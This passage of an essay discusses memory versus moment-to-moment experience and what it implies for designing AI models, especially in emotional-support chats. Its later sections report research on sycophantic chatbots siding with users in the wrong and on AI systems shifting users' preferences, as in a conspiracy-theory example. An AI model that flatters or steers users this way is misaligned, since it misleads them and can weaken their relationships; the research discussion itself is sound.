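The peak and the end had a clear but small effect on answers about happiness in general. When people estimated their own average, single moments had no detectable effect, although their best day and best week still had slightly more weight. A developer who wants to know how something felt could therefore get a better answer by asking a more specific question.

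The month was the same length for everyone, so each person's average was also a fair guide to their total. Memory was reasonably accurate when judged against that total. Its main failing in the experiments is that it ignores length, which hardly matters unless someone is comparing a short episode with a long one.

Scharbert and colleagues also found a different error, and for some feelings it was larger. People remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed than they had reported at the time. Even those who only had to estimate the average of their own answers, which has a correct value, put their anxiety too high by about two-thirds of a standard deviation and their happiness by about half as much. Most of the participants were young women, and some earlier research found that older people exaggerate good feelings more and younger people bad ones, so the size of the error may differ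 in other groups.

### Whole days, journeys and holidays

The laboratory episodes were short and passive, unlike a conversation or a lesson, and in the cold-water study the researchers decided when the episode ended. Users mostly end their own conversations, often because they have what they came for or have given up, so the last minute probably reflects how the rest went. Length may also matter more. Kahneman and colleagues thought it would count when an episode was much longer or shorter than people expected, and a user who sets aside two minutes to change a flight and needs forty will surely remember that it took forty.

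Studies of ordinary life give mixed results. In 2009, the psychologist Talya Miron-Shatz used the day reconstruction method to study whole days in samples from several countries. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises her finding that people's average feelings, weighted by how long each activity lasted, best predicted how they judged the day, and that they largely ignored how it ended. This is understandable, since most days end with brushing one's teeth and going to bed, whatever happened earlier. However, because day reconstruction relies on memory, the feelings it records may share some of the distortions of the overall judgement and so agree with it too closely.

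Journeys seem to lie somewhere in between. *Which Moments Matter?* (2026) found that the worst moment and the end of a public transport trip together best predicted how passengers remembered it. It also cites a 2019 study by Abenoza and colleagues in which a time-weighted average did better than the peak-end rule. In a 2016 smartphone study by Raveau and colleagues, the length of an activity affected how happy people felt while doing it but not how happy they later remembered being.

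The evidence doesn't suggest that the peak-end rule fades as episodes get longer. *Affective integration in climate change communication* lists replications with emotional pictures, smells and demanding memory tasks, and reports recent signs that the effects of peaks and ends grow as a sequence gets longer. A whole day may differ from a long series of pictures because it consists of separate activities, each with its own ending.

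People's judgments of an experience also depend on how long afterward they are asked. When the colonoscopy patients judged their examination again a month later, the worst and final moments still predicted their answers. But the study of Chinese medicine clinics cites research in which the influence of peaks and ends weakened between three and seven weeks after the event. After that, people relied more on general knowledge of what such events are like. A user who rates a conversation two months later may mostly be reporting her general opinion of talking to assistants.

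Holidays last longer than the experiences studied in laboratories, and people choose them and take an active part in them. In 2008, Kemp, Burt and Furneaux tested the peak-end rule on holidays and found that it did not predict remembered happiness especially well. Happiness on the most memorable or unusual day predicted it better.

Wirtz and colleagues asked which feelings make people want to repeat a holiday. They followed 41 American students whose spring breaks lasted 4 to 11 days. Two weeks before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy themselves. During the break, they recorded how they felt when prompted by a handheld computer seven times a day. The students looked back on the holiday a few days after returning and again after about four weeks. A week after that, they said on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now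 knew.

The students expected and remembered a more enjoyable holiday than they had reported while they were there. They also remembered more unpleasant feelings than they had reported. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the many neutral moments, such as waiting for a bus or looking for a sandwich, and so remember the week as more intense than it was. This matches the exaggerated happiness and anxiety that Scharbert and colleagues found years later.

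Students who enjoyed the holiday more at the time were more likely to want to repeat it. But when the researchers considered expected, felt and remembered enjoyment together, only remembered enjoyment directly predicted whether students wanted to go again. Felt enjoyment seemed to affect this only through memory, even though it was measured much more reliably, by combining dozens of reports from each student.

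With only 41 students, the study could have missed a direct effect. The students also reported their recollections and their wishes only a week apart, so a good mood could have raised both, and they never had to act on those wishes by booking anything. Still, the result fits the cold-water study, where people who had been through both trials chose to repeat the one they remembered as easier. If users behave the same way, returning to an assistant is stronger evidence of how someone remembers her conversations than of how they felt at the time.

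None of this settles whether the students would be wrong to go again. Research on a three-week bicycle tour of California found that riders complained of rain, exhaustion and dull companions during the trip, but later described it much more favourably. Mitchell, who led the research, warned in an article from the Association for Psychological Science that such memories may explain why people repeat their mistakes. The same article quotes a more cheerful suggestion, that people may go on holiday partly because they know they will enjoy the anticipation and the memories for longer than the holiday itself. A defender of the experiencing self can accept that as a good reason to go, provided people do get that enjoyment.

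*Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) found that people consistently overestimate how much they will look back on what they have done. They want to look back as much as ever, but the event comes to mind less and less. A cyclist who endures three miserable weeks for the sake of the memories will probably spend less time enjoying them than he expects.

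## Whether both selves can count, and who decides between them

People who misremember an episode may still have good reason to care how they remember it. Kahneman and Riis therefore wanted researchers to measure both how people feel during an episode and how they evaluate it later, but they did not say what to do when an option improves one and harms the other.

Kahneman took much the same position in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for Thinking, Fast and Slow* quotes him treating life satisfaction as "something else entirely" from experience. If he is right, better measurement will not make the two agree. He concluded that a theory of well-being has to consider both selves, but gave no rule for settling their conflicts.

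Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, argues that the right measure depends on the situation. Suppose a woman is thrilled when a rival fails, and is later ashamed of it. Kahneman can count the shame because it is unpleasant, but Alexandrova thinks this misses the woman's conclusion that her gloating was never happiness. Nothing the woman decides now can change the fact that she felt pleasure, but researchers who claim to judge her well-being by her own standards should let her decide what that pleasure was worth. A mountaineer may likewise decide that a gruelling expedition was as good as life gets, whatever she reported on the way up.

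For a painful medical procedure such as a colonoscopy, Alexandrova accepts that discomfort may be all that matters, so a minute-by-minute record is the right measure. In a court, fairness matters more than how the participants feel. When a government considers hiring more social workers for disabled people, their feelings matter alongside their dignity, autonomy and satisfaction with life. She suspects cases as simple as the colonoscopy are rare. Even there, she adds in a note, patients' later judgements are the better guide to whether they will come back for another examination.

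### What a point of satisfaction is worth

In cases like the social workers', somebody still has to weigh feelings against later judgements. *The riddle of experience vs. memory* (Kahneman, 2010) compares a one-week holiday with a two-week holiday whose second week is just as good as the first. The longer holiday is twice as good for the experiencing self but barely better for the remembering self, because the second week adds no new memories.

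Suppose a man has had a pleasant week at the beach and can stay for a second week or go trekking. He is awake for 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week.

| | Second week at the beach | Second week trekking |
|---|---|---|
| Average feeling | +3 | +0.5 |
| Total utility of the week (points × hours) | 336 | 56 |
| Later rating of the whole holiday (0 to 10) | 8.2 | 9.2 |

The beach is better by 280 points of total utility, and the trek by one point of remembered utility. A developer who wants to count both could score each option as

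$$W = T + kR,$$

where $T$ is total utility, $R$ is the later rating, and $k$ is how much total utility one rating point is worth. The trek wins if $k$ is above 280 and loses if it is below. The man could report every feeling and memory with perfect accuracy, and the developer would still not know $k$.

We could estimate $k$ from what people choose, but their choices could be misleading. Kahneman says in the same talk that people choose between memories of experiences and think of the future as "anticipated memories", which he calls a tyranny of the remembering self. If people choose the trek without thinking about how the week will feel, their choices will make $k$ look too high. Other choices err in the other direction. Rationally Speaking (2012), a philosophy blog, mentions the days when people drop all their plans and watch an entire season of *Game of Thrones* in a housecoat. An estimate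 of $k$ from those days would be far lower.

There may also be no correct value of $k$. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman denies that the value of a life can be built up from the values of its moments, or divided back into them. On that view, a developer who sets $k$ at 280 is making a decision about the user's life rather than an estimate.

Some comparisons don't need an exchange rate. In Kahneman's example of two equally satisfied people, the one who is almost always smiling is better off for every value of $k$. Hersch argues that governments don't need to settle the philosophical dispute either, because measures of well-being at particular times are an adequate indirect guide to how well whole lives go. That may be true for a population, but it won't help the man at the beach, because the better week for him depends on the measure used.

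For mixed cases, Alexandrova suggests an interview in which the researcher goes through the record of a person's feelings with them and invites them to revise it in light of their values. Before the man books his trek, an assistant could similarly tell him that he averaged +0.5 on his last one and ask whether he still wants to go. This would settle the question for one holiday without fixing $k$ for everything else in his life. It should also reduce duration neglect, as side-by-side descriptions did in the cold-water research. But the man would be answering from the comfort of home, and he may give little weight to the discomfort of wet boots.

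### The erased holiday and the forgotten operation

Kahneman proposed two thought experiments that remove memory to test how much people care about experience alone. LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow* summarises both. In one, a person plans a holiday knowing that no photographs, videos or memories of it will survive. Many people say they would go back to somewhere they had been happy, while others say they wouldn't bother going.

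The answers could in principle give an exchange rate. If a woman would pay £2,000 for an ordinary holiday in Italy and £800 for the erased one, she seems to value living through it at £800 and the memories at £1,200. But she would also forget the Italian she learned and the friends she made, so the £1,200 covers more than the pleasure of looking back. And someone who would pay nothing for the erased holiday may only think that a fortnight's fun isn't worth the money and the annual leave.

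In a better test, the holiday would be free and would replace two dull weeks that she would forget anyway. Anyone who still saw no reason to go would have to think that pleasure is worthless unless the person remembers it. That is hard to accept, because it would make most of life worthless. Kahneman estimates that a life contains about 600 million moments of roughly three seconds each, and that most of them are forgotten.

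The other thought experiment is an operation without anaesthetic. The patient will scream and beg the surgeon to stop, but will then take a drug that wipes out the memory. Kahneman informally asked people to imagine having this operation and found that most were fairly indifferent to the pain, thinking of their future self as a suffering stranger. The *Rationally Speaking* post finds this callous, and its author reports being "quite protective of my experiencing self". Another example supports the author's view. If a hospital saved money by replacing anaesthetics with the amnesia drug, few people would agree that its patients had lost nothing. People who say they wouldn't mind the pain themselves may not have imagined it well.

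Parfit devised a related case that has since been tested experimentally. A patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. He doesn't know whether he had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday or will have a one-hour painful operation tomorrow. Parfit expected people to hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation. Lee, Shardlow and colleagues (2022), in *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*, tested this with an invented illness that wipes out a week of memory. Patients receive either ten painful treatments during the lost week or one painful treatment the week after. Participants imagined waking up without knowing which applied to them, and said which they hoped it was.

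When the memory would never return, 37 of 45 adults (82%) hoped they had already had the ten treatments. In a second experiment, 31 of 40 (78%) did. When the researchers told a separate group that the memory would soon return, only 18 of 36 (50%) hoped for the ten.

The high figures may not support Kahneman's impression that people don't mind pain they won't remember, because these participants were hoping that the pain was over. A person can be relieved that something is over without being willing to go through it. Asked on the day they fell ill, hardly anyone would choose ten painful injections over one. The drop from 78% to 50% shows that memory matters to some people, but not necessarily that they care about the remembering self's verdict. Painful memories are unpleasant to have, so someone who cared only about how each moment feels would also want to avoid them.

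### Letting the user decide

If nobody can say how to weigh one self against the other, a developer might leave that to each user. Alexandrova favours something like this. She argues that an approach treating people as the judges of their own happiness should give them a say in how researchers measure it, and a person is free to decide that only her feelings from moment to moment matter.

Economists have their own reasons for deferring to choice. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, finds serious conceptual difficulties both in theories that infer people's hidden objectives and in theories that try to measure well-being directly. The alternative is to define welfare by choice, so that one option is clearly better for someone only if they never choose the other when both are available. If the man at the beach chooses the trek whenever he thinks about it at home, and the beach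 whenever his feet hurt, then neither is clearly better for him by this standard. The standard is cautious and hard to abuse, but it can't rank the options when the two selves disagree.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* has a similar example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order her a burger. Both instructions come from Alice, so the assistant can't choose between them just by obeying the user. If it always follows the earlier one, Alice can never change her mind, but if it always follows the later one, it can't help her resist cravings. She could choose a compromise when she sets the rule, such as letting herself cancel it with a day's notice. This would still favor her calmer self, but she would have agreed to that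 in advance.

Medicine usually handles such problems by asking for consent beforehand. Suppose a doctor instead adds the milder final minute to a colonoscopy without telling the patient. When the patient finds out, she says she is glad, because she remembers the examination as not too bad. Her approval is a poor defence of the doctor's decision, since it rests on a memory that the doctor shaped. The doctor also cannot assume that she would have agreed if asked, since a third of the people in the cold-water experiments chose the shorter trial.

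The doctor could simply ask. He could tell her that an extra minute or so will be uncomfortable, but that she will probably remember the whole examination as less painful. If she says yes, he no longer deceives her or uses her body in a way she hasn't agreed to, and that removes the main objection. (It might also weaken the effect, since the trial tested the gentler ending only on patients who didn't know they were getting it.)

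But her consent doesn't show that the extra minute is good for her. She gave it in the waiting room, before anything hurt, and she may have overestimated how much she would look back on the examination. *Forgetting to remember our experiences* found that people made this mistake about other events. She should also be able to withdraw her consent once the extra minute begins. If she tells the doctor to stop, it would be cruel for him to continue on the grounds that she will thank him later.

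An assistant could ask in its settings for permission to end painful conversations more gently. That consent would be weaker than the patient's, because the user might agree in March to something that happens in November, during a crisis she hadn't foreseen. She would need a way to see what the assistant was doing at the time and to turn it off.

### Paternalism

Asking for permission also answers part of Alexandrova's complaint about Kahneman's early work. She says he takes a controversial moral stance when he decides "on behalf of us, his subjects" that summed feelings are a fair approximation of well-being. A developer who chose a measure for millions of users without telling them would be open to the same criticism, whichever self the measure favoured.

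Kahneman replies in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that "we cannot fully trust our preferences to reflect our interests", even when those preferences are based on personal experience (quoted in Margin Notes, a collection of reading notes). The students who chose more cold water are an example.

This is a good reason to correct people's beliefs about how an experience felt, but a much weaker reason to overrule what they then choose. A mountaineer who thinks she enjoyed the climb may be mistaken, and her reports during the climb could show it. Like the van Gogh of legend, a mountaineer who remembers the cold and the fear and would still go again has made no such mistake. An assistant can tell either of them what she reported at the time and then help her plan the next climb.

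But leaving the choice to users doesn't make a developer neutral. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often form their preferences only when asked. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the two figures are equivalent. An assistant that asks users during a difficult conversation whether they want comfort or candour will probably get more requests for comfort than one that asks the next morning. The developer also has to set a default, which most users never change. It would be fairer to tell users what the default is and let them reconsider it at a different time of day or in a different mood.

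### When the user's values have changed

All this assumes that the user has fairly stable values to consult. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, which people can't properly imagine beforehand and which change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Someone who has never been a parent doesn't know what it will be like for her, and once she has a child, she will judge the decision by values that parenthood helped to shape. Paul suggests that such a person can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

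The later self knows what the experience is like, but her opinion doesn't help a person choose if it depends on which option he takes. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes a person considering marriage who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Either choice will look wrong to him once he has made it. It is probably more common for the later self to approve of whichever option the person takes, since many parents are glad they had children and many childless people are glad they didn't.

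A further difficulty arises when the assistant has helped cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives an example in which an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the experience at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further ones at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. Whether three rounds of conspiracy theories were better than being left alone depends on whether the original Bob or the conspiracy theorist is judging.

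| Whose values count | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the time of each round | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob's original values | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's final values | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

The top row resembles the experiencing self's way of counting and the bottom row the remembering self's, although Bob is giving opinions here, not reporting how he feels. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist comes out better in both rows, and in the bottom row it does so even after a single round. It comes out worse only when judged by his original values.

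Giving authority to the original self would protect Bob, but it fails in other cases. The same paper adapts an example of Parfit's about Derek, a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would urge him to write, and would keep urging him even after he became a poet and hated the life, because it would still be serving his original self.

We can't tell from the numbers whether a change was legitimate. Suppose Bob drinks heavily and the assistant tries to persuade him to stop. At first he hates this and rates it at −100, but after he gives up drinking he rates it at +100. The table would be the same, yet most people would now side with the later Bob. The difference must be in how he changed or what he changed into. Sumner's conditions address how he changed. A drinker who stops after learning what alcohol has done to his liver is better informed than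 before, whereas Bob the conspiracy theorist has acquired false beliefs.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight standards for an AI system whose users' values may change, and finds that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious standard allows the system to do something only if every version of the person who could result would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out the conspiracy theories, but it also rules out helping the drinker, because the version of him who still wants to drink would object.

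Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should set limits on it. They propose five, which apply together:

- The user should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- The assistant should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not add to her factual errors.
- It should not increase the conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments.
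- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To limit the size of the shift, Kanwal and Tran compare the user's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as having no assistant. If $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the two at time $t$, they require

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t,$$

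where $B$ limits the total and $\delta_{\max}$ the gap at any one time. Take the woman who asked about a job in another city and later came to care more about living near her parents. Suppose that without the assistant she would have rated the importance of her career at 8 out of 10 for four months running, and that with it her ratings were 8, 7, 6 and 5. The gaps are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If $B$ is 5, the assistant has gone too far, even if she is now entirely happy with her decision.

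This improves on asking only whether she approves, since she would readily approve of an assistant that had talked her into her new values. But nobody can observe the four ratings she would have given without the assistant, so the developer would have to estimate them, perhaps from similar users. The total would also be 6 if the assistant had only asked good questions. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for problems such as addiction, where a large change may restore a person's control over her life. For education, they suggest comparing the assistant with a human tutor. They leave open which changes count as improvements.

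A developer can make some progress without answering that by helping the woman examine why her view changed. The assistant could show her what she wrote about her career in the first month and what it told her afterwards, then ask what changed her mind. If she says that her father fell ill in the second month, her new view has as much authority as anyone's view of their own life. But if she can point only to the assistant's repeated remarks about ambitious people being lonely, her contentment is weak evidence that the assistant served her well.

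## Emotional support conversations

People who ask an assistant for comfort are usually still upset, and the reply that makes them feel better in the moment may not be one they are glad of later. Suppose Ruth writes to an assistant at half past midnight. At her father's birthday dinner, her brother Neil told everyone that she never visits. She answered that he only visits because he wants the house, and left before the cake. She asks the assistant whether she was right to leave.

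The assistant could soothe her by saying that the evening sounds miserable and that she doesn't have to settle anything before morning. It could agree with her that Neil was to blame. Or it could tell her candidly that Neil humiliated her but that her remark about the house probably hurt him too, and ask whether she wants to apologise for it.

If only tonight counted, the agreeing reply would probably be best for the experiencing self, with the soothing one close behind. But the experiencing self also lives through the following weeks. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, each reply changes how Ruth feels for two hours, compared with going to bed without writing. For each week that the quarrel lasts, she feels half a point worse for 112 waking hours, which adds up to 56 points.

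| Reply | Tonight | Effect on the quarrel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 2 × 3 = 6 | None | 6 |
| Agreeing | 2 × 4 = 8 | Lasts a week longer: −56 | −48 |
| Candid | 2 × (−2) = −4 | Ends a week sooner: +56 | 52 |

The candid reply wins only because it shortens the quarrel. If no reply made any difference to the quarrel, the agreeing one would win, and the candid one would leave Ruth worse off than going straight to bed. If the candid reply has a probability $p$ of ending the quarrel a week sooner, and otherwise changes nothing, it beats the soothing reply when

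$$-4 + 56p > 6,$$

which means when $p$ is above about 18%. So even a developer who cares only about feelings needs to know what people do after the conversation.

If someone asks Ruth a month later how the conversation was, the peak-end rule predicts a lower rating for the candid reply, unless it ended kindly. But she may judge the conversation by its outcome. She could be grateful for the push to apologise, or resent it because Neil rejected her apology.

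Her life satisfaction depends on what she wants from her family. Suppose she wants to stay close to Neil. The assistant has heard only her side, so the reply that agrees with her may leave her content with her conduct because of a false belief. Under Sumner's theory, that contentment would have no authority. But if Neil has belittled her for years and she would rather see less of him, an assistant that urges her to apologise is pursuing a goal she doesn't have. It may also be true that Neil was to blame.

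On the narrative view, the dinner's meaning is still open, since it could turn out to be the start of an estrangement or the last row before the two of them began to be honest with each other. The soothing reply leaves both possibilities open. The agreeing reply gives Ruth a story in which she did nothing wrong, and the candid reply gives her something to do that could change the story. By Kauppinen's formula, a reconciliation would add more to her life if she found the words for the apology herself.

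### Happiness straight after a chat

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured how people felt just after conversations like Ruth's. In the study, 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Another 193 people wrote journal entries, spending about a minute on each of twelve topics. The topics ranged from gratitude to depression and hurt feelings. After every conversation or entry, people answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

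People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest on the most unpleasant ones. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4 score the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone followed the user's but was more positive in 90% of cases. When the topic was negative, people's messages became more positive as the conversation went on.

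Heffner and colleagues then built a model of these changes. Earlier research had found that people's happiness from moment to moment depends heavily on whether things turn out better or worse than they expected. The model treats the tone of a person's messages as the thing that turns out better or worse:

$$\text{happiness} \sim \beta_1 e_{\text{first}} + \beta_2 e_{\text{middle}} + \beta_3 e_{\text{last}},$$

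where each $e$ is the tone of a message minus the expected tone. For the first message, the expected tone is neutral, or 5. For later messages, it is the tone of the person's own first message. If Ruth starts at 2, averages 4 in the middle and finishes at 6, her three values are −3, +2 and +4. The first had the largest weight (2.20), followed by the last (0.97). The weight for the middle of the conversation (0.55) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

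The message with the largest weight is therefore one that Ruth wrote before the chatbot had replied. That weight mostly reflects that people are less happy after discussing a quarrel than after discussing a perfect day, a difference the chatbot isn't responsible for. The chatbot can affect the result only through the later messages, and of those the last one counted most.

That resembles the peak-end rule, but Heffner and colleagues asked people how happy they were at that moment, not how the conversation had been. The answer is a single measurement of instant utility, so it gives neither the total utility of the conversation nor its remembered utility. Ruth could rate her happiness at 35 out of 100 because she has just quarrelled with her brother, and still say the conversation was exactly what she needed.

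The comparison with journals is also less informative than it looks. The researchers assigned topics at random, but they don't describe randomly assigning people to the chatbot or the journal. The journal writers were younger on average and more of them were women, though the result held after adjustments for age, gender, education and depression. People's first messages to the chatbot also closely matched the journal entries in length and tone, which suggests that the two groups began in a similar state. A bigger problem is that the average journal entry was only 12 words long. A few minutes with a responsive chatbot improved people's mood more than writing a sentence about depression and moving on to the next topic.

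### When the assistant takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied disputes in which a chatbot either backed the user or didn't. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

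In the experiment closest to Ruth's situation, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove. People whose chatbot endorsed them came away about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

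In two further experiments, people wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute. In their letters, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

Cheng and colleagues took all their measurements straight after the replies, before anyone had looked back, so these results don't show that the experiencing self benefited at the remembering self's expense. They do show that a high rating at the time can go with a lower chance of an apology. Whether Ruth would later regret not apologising depends on whether an apology would have helped, and the researchers did not follow the real conflicts to find out. Some of the 800 may also have had nothing to apologise for.

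The experiments also lack a neutral condition, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. So flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or disapproval may have made them more willing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in a study of conflicts with 1,099 participants. After a single conversation, the flattered group was no more inclined to blame the other person and no less inclined to consider that person's perspective. This fits with disapproval accounting for much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, although how much Ruth blames Neil is not quite the same as how much she feels in the right. If disapproval does account for much of the gap, the candid reply would affect Ruth's quarrel more than the agreeing one.

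One of the experiments with imagined disputes varied the style of the reply as well as its content, so some people read a warm, human-sounding version and others a machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant can therefore probably be gentle with Ruth without having the effect the endorsing replies had, as long as it doesn't also tell her she's right.

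Letting users choose would favour flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Warning people doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

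### A month of conversations

Ruth may write again the next night, and a habit could have different effects from a single chat. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

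People assigned personal topics ended the month very slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own topics (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5). Loneliness fell a little over the month, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the fall may have had another cause, such as the season. People who talked for longer each day were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people. But the researchers did not control how long anyone talked, so loneliness may have led people to talk more.

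These differences are tiny, but averages could hide larger effects on a few people. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that emotional conversations are rare in ordinary use, and that a small group of heavy users accounts for many of them.

The trial tracked loneliness, socialising and dependence, which reveal little about whether people valued the conversations when they looked back. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing immediate effects with longer-term ones. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for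 a relationship. They recorded mood before and after every conversation, and depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being at the start and end of the month.

The warmer versions left people in a better mood than the colder ones, by about 2.5 points out of 100, and this benefit shrank over the weeks. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked with the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed opportunity rather than harm.

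A benefit that fades is different from one that people come to regret. If a lift of 2.5 points lasted an hour, it would raise the average for a day of 16 waking hours by about 0.16 points. A questionnaire at the end of the month would barely detect that, even if the lift had been real and welcome every time. Someone who favors the experiencing self can count those hours as a small gain, and nothing in the trial suggests that the remembering self would regret them.

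The trial gives better evidence of a different split, between wanting the AI and liking it. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people given warm versions became sadder about parting from the AI and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which in Kahneman's terms means that their decision utility rose while their instant utility fell.

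Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar effect after only five minutes. People said whether they would rather tell a person or an AI about a recent emotional experience, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human. Ruth's return tomorrow would therefore be poor evidence that tonight's conversation was better than calling a friend.

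A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to showing a conflict between feelings and later judgement. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. People felt better and more understood after talking with the flattering chatbot than after talking with the neutral one. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their general mood was no different.

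Another of the experiments suggests how this might happen. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people expected that making a friend or relative understand them would take slightly more effort, and they felt less need to discuss the matter further. Neil might start to seem harder to talk to than an assistant that grasps her point at once. However, the effects are small, and the researchers deliberately chose topics where people were considering something unwise, so flattery may have less effect in ordinary conversations.

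*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship with the characters predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The result is suggestive at best, because only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey and users chose for themselves how to use the service.

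Even the two trials that followed people's feelings after each chat did not compare how someone judged a conversation that night with how they judged it weeks later. The closest attempt is still the one by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, which had eight participants and a gap of about two days. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) examined 60 papers that built systems for emotional conversation and found that 57 of them aimed only at relief. None of the 91 publications in its wider sample followed users over time.

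### Comfort that lasts

In some studies, people felt better and stayed better, so the interests of the experiencing self and the remembering self did not conflict. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, among the 173 people who replied, distress had fallen by 9.8 points since the start, compared with 7.3 in the control group. The advantage had been larger after a week, and the one-month comparison was exploratory. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) gave students a purpose-built well-being app for six weeks and found gains in positive feelings. The students used it 3.5 days a week on average, though the researchers required only two.

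Both tools were designed for a specific task, unlike the general-purpose chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and that may matter more than whether a reply is pleasant. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support, which found short-term relief of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so they had little chance of detecting a long-term effect.

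### Feeling worse first

The candid reply means some discomfort for Ruth tonight in exchange for a benefit later. Expressive writing, which the psychologist James Pennebaker introduced in the 1980s, involves the same trade-off. *The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors* describes the usual version, in which people write about a traumatic or difficult experience for about 20 minutes a day over four days. They often feel worse immediately afterwards, according to *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*. But early studies found that people who had done it went to the doctor less often, and Joshua Smyth's meta-analysis of 13 studies found an average benefit of 0.47 standard deviations.

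Later work suggests that the benefit is smaller and less certain. *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress* notes that the largest combined analysis found a positive effect overall, while several others found little or no improvement in mental health. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* cites a combined analysis that found no significant long-term effect on symptoms of depression, though people did better with more sessions and a more specific topic.

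If writing does help, the two selves may agree about it. Suppose each of four sessions lowers Ruth's mood by 3 points for an hour, a total loss of 12 point-hours. If the writing then lifts her mood by only a tenth of a point for 16 hours a day, she gains 1.6 point-hours a day and is ahead after eight days. Her experiencing self then has as good a reason to write as her remembering self. Anyone who stops measuring her mood on the first evening will miss this gain.

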